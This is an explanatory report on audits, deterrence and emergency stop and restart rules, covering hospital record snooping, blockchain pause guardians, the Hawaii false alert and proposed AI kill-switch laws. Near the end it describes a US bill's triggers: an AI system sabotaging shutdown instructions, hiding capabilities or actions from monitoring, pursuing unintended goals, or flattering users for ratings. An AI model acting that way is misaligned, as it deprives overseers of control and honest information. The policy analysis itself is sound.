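To be compared, the penalty and the gain must be in the same units, such as what the employee would pay to avoid one or obtain the other. Suppose reading the file is worth $50 to the employee and a suspension would cost them $20,000. If the hospital reviews 5 per cent of overrides and the reviewer recognises half of the improper ones reviewed, the expected penalty is $500, ten times the gain. But for an employee who could sell a celebrity's file for $5,000, the gain would still exceed the expected penalty. To deter that sale with the same penalty and reviewer, the hospital would have to review more than half of all overrides.

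Deterrence depends on what employees believe these chances are. A log won't deter someone who doesn't know it exists, however carefully the hospital reviews it. An IT expert interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Nursing Ethics in Shaping Information Security Culture* said that knowing about an audit trail is an additional reason not to open data without authorisation.

The penalty may also be milder than the law suggests. According to *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026), the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, assessed more than 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations between January and mid-October 2026, but it has prosecuted only 16 healthcare staff in the last decade. These numbers don't give a rate of prosecution, because they cover different periods and a report may not involve a crime. Still, prosecution is rare, and discipline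 by the employer probably matters much more.

People may not multiply the terms as the formula does. A survey at one medical centre in Taiwan, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, found that the certainty of punishment added less to staff's intention to comply when they perceived more computer monitoring. The survey measured what people said they would do, so it is only weak evidence about behaviour.

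### How many overrides can a reviewer read?

Imagine two hospitals where 1 per cent of overrides are improper. Each has one reviewer with time to read 500 overrides a month. The reviewer at the busier hospital picks which ones to read at random.

| | Busy hospital | Quiet hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides a month | 10,000 | 50 |
| Improper overrides | 100 | One every two months |
| Overrides the reviewer reads | 500 | All 50 |
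| Improper overrides the reviewer meets | About 5 | All of them |
| Chance that an improper override gets a review | 5% | 100% |

To deter the same employee, the busy hospital needs a penalty 20 times as large. It would do better to reduce overrides, for example by changing the rules that block ordinary work, so that the same staff could review a larger share of them.

Random review works better against habitual snoopers. If an employee misuses an override once a month for a year, the reviewer has a 46 per cent chance of reading at least one of the 12 entries. If the reviewer recognises only half of the improper overrides they read, the chance of catching the employee falls to 26 per cent.

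Software can direct the reviewer to entries that look more suspicious. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes a program that links personnel data with the access log and flags staff who open the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbours or VIPs. Somebody in the privacy office must follow up every alert, because a nurse may have opened a neighbour's record to treat them.

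Another method removes entries that have an innocent explanation, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the file. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) cites work by Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) in which generated explanations accounted for over 94 per cent of accesses. If that held for the busy hospital's overrides, about 600 would remain, and the reviewer could read most of them. The share would probably be lower for overrides, though, since staff use them when the system finds no ordinary reason for access. The method could also remove the entry of a snooper who treated the patient last week but opened the file today out of curiosity.

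Many organisations don't always have staff with the time and expertise to check the alerts they already get. The National Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026) reports this from interviews and workshops with the people who handle these cases in England's health and care services. Organisations often detect misuse only after a patient complains or a colleague notices something, so nobody knows how much misuse there is.

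### An email the same night

The best direct evidence that an alert changes behaviour comes from a trial at a large American academic medical centre, reported in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees for opening records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them on the night of the access, saying that the system had identified them opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The centre disciplined all 444 employees after the trial ended.

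| | Email the same night | No email |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Repeats involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The email showed employees that somebody had noticed, which must have raised their estimate of the chance of review from perhaps very low to nearly certain, though the official penalty stayed the same.

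However, everyone in the trial had already snooped once, so it doesn't show whether the prospect of an email prevents a first violation. Nearly all the repeat violations involved the same patient as the first, which suggests that the email mostly stopped people from going back to a file they were following, such as a relative's. Every email went out on the night of the violation, so the trial also can't show whether one sent a month later would have worked as well. In the control group, 27 per cent of the repeats came within ten days of the first violation, so a monthly email would have come too late to prevent many of them.

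The article also calls the trial "nonrandomized" but says that the centre chose the warned employees at random. Its description of the statistics mentions hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently text left over from a different study. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. None of this would plausibly explain a gap between 2 and 40 per cent, but a second hospital should repeat the trial. Testing the email on staff who had used an override would be especially useful, since they have already clicked past one warning.

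### Audit games

A hospital that can't review every access has to choose which ones to review, and a calculating employee will look for the kinds it neglects. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which the hospital first commits to a chance of reviewing each kind of access and to a level of punishment. The employee learns these and then chooses the violation with the best expected payoff.

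Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit scheme, like a cipher, should work even when everyone knows how it operates. The hospital can reveal its audit plan but pick the entries to review at random, so an employee knows the odds of review but not whether a reviewer will read a particular entry.

In the model, *p* is the chance of review and *x* is the punishment. The employee's expected payoff is

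*p* × (benefit if the hospital finds the violation − *x*) + (1 − *p*) × (benefit if it doesn't)

The hospital's expected payoff is

*p* × (payoff if it finds the violation) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if an outsider finds it) − *a* × *x*

The hospital does worse when an outsider, such as a journalist or the government, exposes the violation. The last term is the harm from harsh punishment, such as a fearful workplace, which the hospital suffers whether or not anyone snoops. One example is the Norwegian staff who, because of the log, avoided files they should have read.

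An invented example shows why the hospital shouldn't divide its reviews evenly. Suppose a reviewer can check only one of two records each night, a celebrity's or an ordinary patient's. Reading the celebrity's record is worth 12 points to a snooper, and reading the ordinary patient's is worth 4. If the reviewer catches the snooper, the snooper keeps that benefit but loses 20 points.

| Chance of review (celebrity / ordinary) | Snooper's payoff, celebrity | Snooper's payoff, ordinary patient |
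|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | +2 | −6 |
| 70% / 30% | −2 | −2 |

The even split wastes effort on the record that tempts nobody. With a 70/30 split, the same reviewer makes both violations unprofitable. Blocki and colleagues prove more generally that in the best plan, apart from some extreme cases, all the kinds of violation that the hospital reviews are equally tempting, and it doesn't review kinds that are less tempting than these even without review.

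More recent theory suggests that a hospital may gain little by adjusting its audit plan as it goes. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) model an agency that checks claims for benefits or credit from claimants who may lie in whatever pattern harms it most. Under their assumptions, an agency that sets its audit rates after seeing the claims does no better than one that fixes them in advance. They also prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits never leave the agency worse off. The penalty result seems less applicable to a hospital, because their model leaves out the fearful workplace that Blocki and colleagues include.

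### When to show a warning

*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) adds a warning screen to the game. When a suspicious request arrives, the software decides at once whether to warn the user that the access may be investigated. The user can then quit or go ahead. At the end of each day, the hospital reviews some of the accesses.

Under one set of their payoffs, a warning can help without extra reviews. A snooper gains 400 points if nobody reviews the access and loses 2,000 if somebody does, so the snooper expects to gain as long as the chance of review is below one in six. If the hospital can review only 10 per cent of suspicious accesses and gives no warnings, the snooper expects to gain 160 points and goes ahead.

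Suppose the software warns 60 per cent of these users at random, and the hospital spends all its reviews on the accesses that follow a warning. A warned user then faces a one-in-six chance of review, so snooping is no longer worth the risk and snoopers back out. Snoopers among the other 40 per cent see no warning and go uncaught. The hospital prevents 60 per cent of the violations with the same number of reviews.

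A user who sees no warning knows that nobody will check, so a snooper could keep trying until no warning appears. To counter this, Yan and colleagues set aside a small part of the review budget for people who quit after a warning and then try again. Snoopers could also wait until late in the day, when the reviews have run out, so the software spends the budget more slowly towards the end. It still seems unwise for a real hospital to review none of the accesses that drew no warning.

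The researchers tried the method on logs of about 10.75 million accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center over 56 working days in 2017. The rules flagged about 460 accesses a day for reasons such as the employee and the patient sharing a surname, an address or a department, or living within half a mile of each other. The researchers assumed that the hospital could review 30, 50 or 70 of these a day. By a rough calculation from their payoffs, about 72 well-chosen reviews a day would make every kind of violation unprofitable without any warnings, so 70 was nearly enough.

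Choosing when to warn improved the hospital's expected payoff by from 16 per cent with 30 reviews to 77 per cent with 70, when the assumed loss from warnings was lowest. With the highest assumed loss and a larger reserve for repeated attempts, the improvement ranged from 3 to 62 per cent.

These results are calculated for an imaginary snooper who knows the odds and reasons perfectly, though the alerts were real. The payoffs reflect one expert's judgement, and the harm done by warnings is especially uncertain. In Vanderbilt's logs, 18.6 per cent of warned users stopped at the warning, and most of them were presumably doing their jobs, since the great majority of alerts are false. The researchers valued the loss from stopping a legitimate user at 1 to 10 points, against 400 to 2,000 for a missed violation, and acknowledged that nobody has a perfect measure of that loss. Ten points is far too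 low if a doctor stops at the warning and then treats a patient without an important test result.

### Snooping after a disaster in Vancouver

A recent case shows how staff behaved with warnings and reviews in place. In April 2025 a driver killed 11 people at a street festival in Vancouver, and 32 people went to hospitals and other facilities in the area. *Privacy breaches following the Lapu Lapu Day Festival* (2026), by British Columbia's privacy regulator, the OIPC, found that 36 workers opened the records of 16 of these patients without authorisation, in 71 incidents. Curiosity was by far the most common reason they gave.

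Deterrence failed for these 36 people. All but one had completed compulsory privacy training, and several had clicked through a notice that required them to confirm that they had a legitimate need for the record, which was false. The health authorities disciplined all of their employees who were involved, usually by suspending them and in some cases by dismissing them. The staff may have underestimated the risk of being disciplined. All three health authorities had confidentiality agreements, but only two of the agreements mentioned consequences and only one mentioned that the organisation monitors its systems. The regulator recommended that the agreements and the training state both points plainly.

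The evidence on warnings is mixed. Fraser Health, one of the authorities, added special notices to the records of identified patients, and no unauthorised access occurred afterwards. But the notices went up after the first rush of interest, and the authorities were also reminding staff about privacy, so the notices may be only part of the reason. The regulator thought the overall effect of such notices was hard to gauge.

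Reviewers did much better at catching misuse than the notices did at preventing it. They knew which patients would attract snoopers, so they could check a few dozen records closely instead of sampling millions of entries. This approach depends on knowing the likely targets, so it would miss somebody reading an ex-partner's file.

According to OIPC's *Information and Privacy Commissioner confirms health authority updates following snooping incidents* (2026), the health authorities have since addressed all nine recommendations. One was to continue introducing software that raises alerts in real time and blocks improper access where possible. The regulator expects less snooping as a result but has not yet published any figures.

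Unlike these general notices, the email in the American trial was personal, referring to something the employee had done that day. This may be why it seems to have worked better, although it also reached people after a violation rather than before one.

### Teammates and a central team

Google divides the review of overrides between two groups, according to Barrett and colleagues. An engineer's own team looks for bad practice and for abuse by insiders, perhaps by going through the past week's break-glass events at its regular meeting. Teammates know what the work requires, so they can notice when a colleague keeps using an override to reach something the colleague probably doesn't need. The meeting also puts some social pressure on engineers to use safer tools and may reveal that a tool is missing.

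A central team looks for intruders from outside. An attacker may break into one team's systems and use them to reach another's, leaving one or two odd entries in each team's log. No single team would think much of these, but the central team can connect them. It can also set tripwires, extra alerts that few people know about. Blocki and colleagues recommend openness, but secrecy makes sense here because the central team wants to catch intruders and can't expect to deter them.

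Both groups need a log that shows what happened. A reviewer who reads "opened an administrator session" learns almost nothing about what the engineer did next. Even a full transcript can be hard to follow, and a skilled insider can get around many recording tools. Barrett and colleagues prefer small tools that each do one thing, because the log then lists the specific actions.

Google also asks for reasons in a form that a program can check. A support worker who opens a customer's payment details enters the customer's case number rather than a phrase like "customer problem". A program can then confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened that case, so people need to read only the mismatches. The hospital logs in Norway also included reasons, but a program could not check a phrase like "quality assurance" against other records.

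The refund company could do the same for its emergency stop. If Ana's order had to cite the number of the monitoring alert that worried her, a program could confirm that the alert existed before she stopped the system. She would also need a way to stop it without an alert number, since the monitoring might have missed the problem. The reviewers would read those cases first.

### Thieves, seniors and acts that nobody can undo

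For a thief who uses Ana's credential, the penalty in the deterrence formula is close to zero, so no amount of review will deter the theft. Review also does little to deter an employee who is about to leave the country or is too upset to think about consequences. Some of the workers in British Columbia cited emotional distress or grief.

An alert helps against a thief only if it leads someone to act. The company should send it to Ana as well as to her colleagues, on a device that the thief is unlikely to control. Ana knows at once that she didn't order the stop, while a colleague may need half an hour to decide whether it was reasonable.

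Reviewers may also be reluctant to accuse someone powerful. Suppose a hospital reviews every override, and its reviewer reports half of the improper ones by nurses but only a tenth of those by senior consultants. The penalty for consultants would then have to be five times as large to deter them equally. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the original model to auditors who lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. A hospital could send consultants' overrides to a senior doctor in another department, who understands the medicine and doesn't work under them.

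Friendship can have the same effect as rank. Barrett and colleagues note that an internal reviewer may be close to the person under review, while an outside auditor may want to be hired again. Even when a reviewer reports misuse, a penalty isn't certain. The National Data Guardian's contributors said that the staff who protect information and the personnel department that handles discipline had different priorities.

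Later review is weakest against a single act that does great and permanent harm. Zhao and Johnson modelled a company that lets employees give themselves extra access, then audits them and penalises abuse. They favour this over strict limits for much of a company's information. However, Tuck's *A Longer Leash*, an article from Johnson's business school, reports that they caution against using it for a company's most sensitive data, because one leak could cost more than any penalty an employee could pay. In such cases, the company needs a second person's approval beforehand.

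### How fast must an alert arrive?

For deterrence, a review can come weeks later and still work, as long as employees believe it will come. An alert meant to limit the damage has a deadline. Someone must receive it, judge it and reverse the action before the harm becomes permanent:

*time to send the alert + time until someone responds + time to check + time to reverse < time until lasting harm*

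Suppose the refund company's alert takes one minute to send, a colleague responds 30 minutes later, checking takes 15 minutes and restarting the system takes 10. The company would then need 56 minutes to correct a malicious stop. That is soon enough if customers can wait two hours for a refund without serious trouble, but too late if some would miss a rent payment after half an hour. In that case, the colleague's response is the obvious step to speed up.

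A quick response can protect other patients' files, though it can't undo the reading of the first. If a thief copies 100 patient files a minute and the hospital cuts off access after the same 46 minutes of sending, waiting and checking, the thief gets 4,600 files. Responding in five minutes instead of 30 would reduce this to 2,100. A rule that each override opens only one patient's file would reduce it much further, even if nobody responded to the alert.

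The person who receives the alert must also be able to reverse the action. At the refund company, alerting a security officer at 3:01 achieves little if the operations manager is the only one who can restart the system and doesn't see the alert until 8:00.

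## Why let one person stop a system but require several to restart it?

Overriding a restriction on a patient's record or signing in with a root account gives someone access to data, from one file to everything a company holds. An emergency stop only halts one system, so the case for requiring a second person is weaker. It still exists, because someone could stop the system by mistake, in bad faith or with a stolen credential.

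Restarting puts a possibly faulty system back into operation, and a restart can usually wait. Suppose the refund company's system is wrongly paying out $5,000 a minute, while halting it costs $100 a minute in complaints and late payments. Suppose also that a second opinion takes ten minutes and is always right.

| Decision | Cost of waiting if the first person is right | Loss prevented if the first person is wrong | A second opinion pays if the chance of error is above |
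|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | $50,000 in wrong refunds | $5,600, if a wrongful stop would last 56 minutes | 90% |
| Restart | $1,000 in delayed refunds | $300,000, if the fault would run for another hour | 0.3% |

With these invented figures, Ana should wait for a colleague before stopping the system only if about nine in ten such stops are wrongful, but she should wait before restarting it if there is even a one in 300 chance that the fault is still there. This result depends on the fault doing much more harm than the interruption. If the interruption does more harm, as it might in an intensive care unit, the argument for stopping alone fails.

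### The red button on a machine

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines (ISO 13850), separates stopping from restarting. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression. It then stays in effect, and no start command may work on the stopped parts, until someone resets it by hand.

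A worker resets the stop by releasing the button, but under the standard this must not start the machine. Someone has to give a separate start command, because the person at the button may not be able to see a colleague whose arm is still in the machine.

The standard also requires designers to build the stop so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing it. Designers must therefore plan how the machine can stop without creating new hazards, for example by slowing down at a certain rate or shutting down its parts in a set order. If the refund company had already decided what happens to half-finished payments, Ana wouldn't need to think about them at three in the morning.

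ISO 13850 requires a machine's instructions to tell users to look for the cause of an emergency stop before they release the button, according to IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches. The standard doesn't require several people for a restart, but IDEC suggests a way to involve more people when several of them are working in a danger zone. Any one of them can press the stop. Each worker then fastens a personal padlock to the switch and keeps the key, so nobody can reset the machine until they have all removed their locks.

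Anyone can press a factory stop button without proving who they are. This is tolerable because the person has to be standing next to the machine, where others can probably see them. Someone could send a stop order over a network from anywhere, so the sender needs a credential, which a thief can steal.

### Compound's pause guardian

Compound is a decentralised finance service, in which programs on the Ethereum blockchain hold and lend customers' money without a bank. Owners of a token called COMP vote on changes to the programs. According to Compound, any change takes at least a week, with two days for review, three for voting and two more before it takes effect.

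The final two-day delay gives customers time to leave if they dislike a change. But the delay would also keep honest administrators from protecting customers quickly if someone found a critical bug, as the security company OpenZeppelin (2019) explained in an audit of the code. Compound therefore added a "pause guardian", which can immediately switch off four functions: new deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidation (in which others repay part of a borrower's debt and take the collateral). It can't stop customers from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans.

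In the version OpenZeppelin first examined, the guardian could also switch the functions back on. Compound removed that power, so restarting them now takes the ordinary vote. One benefit is that a thief with the guardian's credentials can't reopen a function while others are still repairing it.

The audit found two ways a dishonest guardian could misuse the role. The guardian originally helped to appoint its successor and could have blocked its own replacement, so Compound gave the appointment to the administrator alone. A guardian could also gain financially from a stop, even though stopping the system gives it no access to anything. It could borrow money for a risky bet, then avoid the loss by pausing liquidation if the market moved the wrong way. This problem is harder to remove. OpenZeppelin advised Compound to weigh this risk against the risk of a bug in liquidation itself, and Compound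 kept the guardian's power to pause it.

Requiring a vote to resume also means that a mistaken pause lasts at least a week. A newer version, Compound III, appears to have relaxed the rule. According to Compound's *Governance*, the guardian's command sets each function, including withdrawals, to paused or not paused, which suggests that the guardian can also resume them.

Omelchenko reports in *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets* that Compound used a pause of this kind in November 2025. A token that customers used as collateral was trading at $0.86, but Compound's price feed still showed $1.06, so customers could have borrowed more than their collateral was worth. Compound halted withdrawals and new borrowing in three markets and reopened withdrawals in two about a day later. By then a closely related token, also used as collateral, had lost almost all its value, so the pause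 looks justified. Customers in those two markets couldn't withdraw their money for a day, but they would have waited a week if reopening had needed a fresh vote.

### Who holds the guardian's power?

The pause guardian is a group called the Community Multi-Sig, not one person. A multisig is a blockchain account that acts only when a set number of its members sign. *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025), a funding proposal that was later cancelled, lists seven signers paid $1,500 a month each and two security companies that serve without pay. The group holds "fire drills" every quarter. The proposal doesn't give the number of signatures needed for a pause.

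In the older version of Compound, this small quorum can stop functions that only a large vote can restart. In Compound III, the same group can apparently do both. It has also gained other powers over time and can now cancel proposals it considers malicious, which gives it some influence over the vote that is supposed to control it.

At Gearbox, another lending service, *Pausable/Unpausable admin* allows an ordinary account with a single key to hold the pausing role, so that its holder can react quickly, but recommends a multisig for resuming. In the developers' discussion *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, one contributor proposed letting any member of a list pause and two resume, so that if one member went rogue and paused the service, the others could restart it. This is an argument for keeping the restart quorum small, since a rogue member's pause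 lasts until enough of the others assemble.

### A pause after 46 minutes

Kelp DAO issues a token called rsETH and runs a "bridge" that moves it between blockchains. On 18 April 2026 an attacker tricked the bridge into releasing tokens that nobody had paid for. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) gives the times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
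| 17:35 | The attacker takes rsETH worth about $292 million |
| 18:21 | Kelp's emergency multisig pauses its main programs |
| 18:26 | The attacker tries to take about $100 million more and fails |
| 18:28 | The attacker tries the same transfer again and fails |

If the group had taken just over five minutes longer, Kelp would probably have lost another $100 million. But the pause came too late to recover the first $292 million. According to OpenZeppelin, the attacker deposited most of the stolen tokens with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed $190 million against them. It isn't clear how much of the 46 minutes was spent noticing the theft and how much was spent collecting signatures, so one person acting alone might not have been much faster.

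Aave then had to stop part of its own service. It froze rsETH and then, on 20 April, WETH, a widely used form of Ethereum's currency, according to BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026). The WETH freeze covered five blockchains and markets with more than $6.7 billion in reserves, and most of the customers affected had never used rsETH. BlockSec considers the freeze the only way to limit the damage, but notes that nobody has calculated its full cost.

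Reopening took much longer than freezing. Aave had to assess the risks in each market separately, and four days after the theft, five of the six affected markets were still frozen. Some of this delay would occur under any restart rule, because someone first has to check whether the system is safe.

In response to the same crisis, the Security Council of Arbitrum, another blockchain, used a much broader emergency power. The council can replace some of Arbitrum's core programs, and it used this ability to move about $71 million out of the attacker's reach without the attacker's key. BlockSec thinks this was probably the right decision, but warns that the council could move anyone's money in the same way. A dishonest pause guardian could inconvenience every customer but couldn't move their money, so the argument for letting one person act alone doesn't extend to a power like the council's.

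### Acting first and seeking approval later

The law sometimes lets an official act before getting approval. Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government normally needs an order from a special court before it can wiretap a suspected foreign agent in the country. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the wiretap at once, but must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the court refuses, or seven days pass without an order, the surveillance must end. The government then generally can't use what it learned, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. Congress set the deadline at 24 hours in 1978 and extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

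A company could apply the same idea by letting one person order a provisional stop that lapses unless a quorum confirms it in time. But when an unapproved wiretap lapses, the surveillance ends and the suspect regains normal legal protection, whereas when an unconfirmed stop lapses, a possibly dangerous system restarts without anyone having checked it. If Ana's colleagues slept through the deadline, the refund system would start paying out money again. ISO 13850 avoids this by making the stop last until a person resets it, but an unjustified stop then also lasts until somebody deals with it.

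Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes time limits for stopping the software that runs traffic lights, heating and power supply in cities. A longer stop requires a more deliberative body:

| Action | Who may order it | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | A duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
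| Municipal pause | A designated city official | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality passes its limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board that includes residents | Serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

Whoever orders an override must normally cite a measurement that has passed an agreed limit, but the duty engineer may act before all the evidence is in if immediate harm is plausible. Every override leads to a public notice, a log and a report.

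The operator stop needn't leave the city without working traffic lights. The engineer may switch the system only to a fallback that the city has already tested, such as fixed timings that give pedestrians a turn in every cycle. This makes a wrongful stop less harmful, and if the system goes back to normal after four hours, it will have run safely until then.

Mushkani tested the fallbacks in simulations. In one, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by six seconds. In another, which simulated a power shortage, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 5.6 times as much electricity, relative to demand, as other customers did without the fallback. With it, the ratio fell to 0.69, and the total shortfall stayed the same. These results suggest that a well-chosen fallback can be fairer than the normal program with little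 loss in overall performance. The simulations don't test whether people would use overrides well, because they include no mistaken or dishonest ones. Mushkani acknowledges that a real city would have to guard against strategic overrides.

The four-hour limit may also be awkward. If a safety fault takes five hours to repair, the engineer's authority runs out first, and the grounds for the municipal pause don't mention safety. In *Controlled BTG*, Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman (2020) set no default time limit in their design for emergency access to medical devices. They feared that staff would forget the limit during an emergency and suddenly lose access, so access lasts until a clinician ends it.

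### The false missile alert in Hawaii

In Hawaii, one person could send an emergency alert, but nobody had prepared a way to correct a false one. On the morning of 13 January 2018, the state's emergency management agency was running a drill, and an officer mistook the recorded exercise message for a real one. The officer sent phones across Hawaii a warning that a ballistic missile was incoming and that this was not a drill. The software asked for confirmation, and the officer gave it. As with the drug cabinet at Vanderbilt, the confirmation step didn't prevent the mistake, because the person confirming had the facts wrong.

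The agency cancelled the alert within about five minutes. This stopped further transmission, but people who had already received the warning got no notice that it was false. Staff had no correction ready and had to work out what kind of message they could send. The correction went out 38 minutes after the alert.

Afterwards the agency required two people to send an alert and prepared a cancellation message that staff could send within seconds. The two-person rule would probably have prevented the mistake, because the officer's colleagues had understood that it was a drill. But residents might have only about 15 minutes to find shelter from a real missile, and waiting for a second person could use up some of that time. The prepared cancellation doesn't delay a real warning, and it would have ended the false alarm after perhaps five minutes instead of 38.

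A false warning can frighten more than a million people, so it does more harm than most wrongful stops. The delay in correcting it is still relevant, because a wrongful stop also takes longer to correct when several people must approve the restart. If operators answer at night as often as assumed earlier, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least two of the refund company's five will answer within ten minutes. If Ana realises she has made a mistake and can count as one of the two, only one colleague has to answer, and the chance rises to 76 per cent.

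### Repeated false stops

People may also trigger false emergency responses on purpose. Mosenia (2017), in *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things*, demonstrated attacks that do this to the automatic emergency responses of home and industrial monitoring systems. Mosenia lists danger to life, economic damage and "unintended ignorance" among the possible consequences. After many false alarms, owners may ignore the next one or switch the system off, as people do with a smoke alarm that sounds whenever they cook. An attacker could exploit this by triggering false alarms until the owner disables the system, and then doing the real damage.

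The same could happen to a stop that one person can order. Suppose the refund company has one real emergency every two years and one false stop a month. Then 24 of every 25 stops are false. Managers would have good reason to expect the next stop to be false, and might approve the restart without looking for a fault. They might also take away Ana's power to order a stop, which would leave the company without a quick stop when it needed one.

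Protective shrouds, which ISO 13850 covers, make it harder to press a stop button by accident, and a confirmation screen does the same in software. Neither prevents a deliberate false stop, so the company could also limit the number of stops that one credential can order in a week without a second person. An attacker using Ana's credential might use up its allowance before a real emergency, so her colleagues would need their own allowances.

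### Systems that are dangerous to stop

Some systems are dangerous to stop. ISO 13850 doesn't apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Stopping a press, for example, doesn't free a hand caught in it. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists burns and trapping among the hazards that may remain after a machine is off.

Medical devices are a clearer case, because a patient may depend on one from minute to minute. Tasali and colleagues argue that such systems must put availability ahead of other security goals. Their design grants emergency access even when the system can't carry out the obligations attached to it, and audits that access more heavily afterwards. Their argument is about who may control a device, but it applies more strongly to switching one off. A nurse who wrongly opens a ventilator's settings has done no harm yet, but after wrongly switching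 it off may have only minutes to correct the mistake.

The hospital could still let one nurse act alone by making the emergency button safer. Suppose a program that automatically adjusts the ventilator starts making strange changes. The button could disconnect the program and keep the ventilator running, but return it to settings a doctor had approved for that patient. Reconnecting the program could then require a doctor and an engineer. Switching off the ventilator would remain a separate decision with its own rules.

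## Who may stop an AI system now, and how many people must agree?

Hospitals have little outside guidance on how many people must agree to disconnect an AI program from a ventilator. European law calls for a stop button on certain AI systems but doesn't specify how many people must agree to press it. In the United States, the most detailed proposal would let one cabinet member order an AI company to shut its system down. The leading AI companies have published some of their procedures, but these don't make clear whether one employee may act alone.

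### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers. The maker must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

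Neither article sets the number of people who must agree to stop a system. An organisation could probably require two overseers to agree, but a stop button that doesn't work until a second person is available fits poorly with a duty to let the overseers interrupt the system.

When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another physical trait, the Act bars the organisation from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act does not require a second person to halt such a system.

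As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 14 to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 won't cover every dangerous system. Paying refunds, for example, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act probably wouldn't require the refund company to give Ana a stop button.

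### One Secretary decides under the American bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. In late November it was still in committee, and Lieu wanted to pass it before the new Congress begins in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

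Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Consultation is weaker than multi-party approval, because the Secretary could go ahead even if both objected. The order would also come before any review:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after it becomes aware |
| The Secretary orders a stop or a milder measure | None |
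| The company carries out the order, warns users and confirms that it has complied | As soon as practicable |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers | Five days after the request, or the request fails |
| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

Asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. If the company asks at the last moment and the Secretary never replies, the request fails after seven days and the order stands. Emergency wiretaps, by contrast, lapse after seven days unless a court approves them. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for restarting the system.

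A wrongful order could therefore be expensive. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a week's halt would cost it nearly $10 million in sales and also harm its customers. Penalties for defying the order could reach $20 million a day, so most companies would presumably obey it before contesting it.

The Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. An official who merely expected an incident tomorrow could not use this power today. But the definition of an incident is broad. One kind requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other three have no minimum harm:

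- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Taken literally, the last could include a customer-service program that learned to flatter people for better ratings. The bill requires the action ordered to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a company over flattery, but the Secretary would judge that first, and a court might not consider it for months.

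In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) warn that the kill switches lawmakers want leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would stop, and what would justify using them. Lieu and Moran's bill specifies who would act, at least within government, and lists the possible measures, from suspending one user to shutting down the whole system. It is least clear about what would justify those measures, because its triggers range from mass deaths to any unintended goal.

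The bill doesn't specify who acts inside the company. A company could let one engineer carry out the order or require five executives to agree, as long as it could still comply in time. The bill also doesn't cover cases where an engineer sees the danger before the government does.

A second federal proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, has made less progress. In September 2026, Republican Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance it, and the Senate blocked the request (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single senator can defeat such a request by objecting, so the result is weak evidence of how many senators support the idea.

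### A shutdown without a shutdown law

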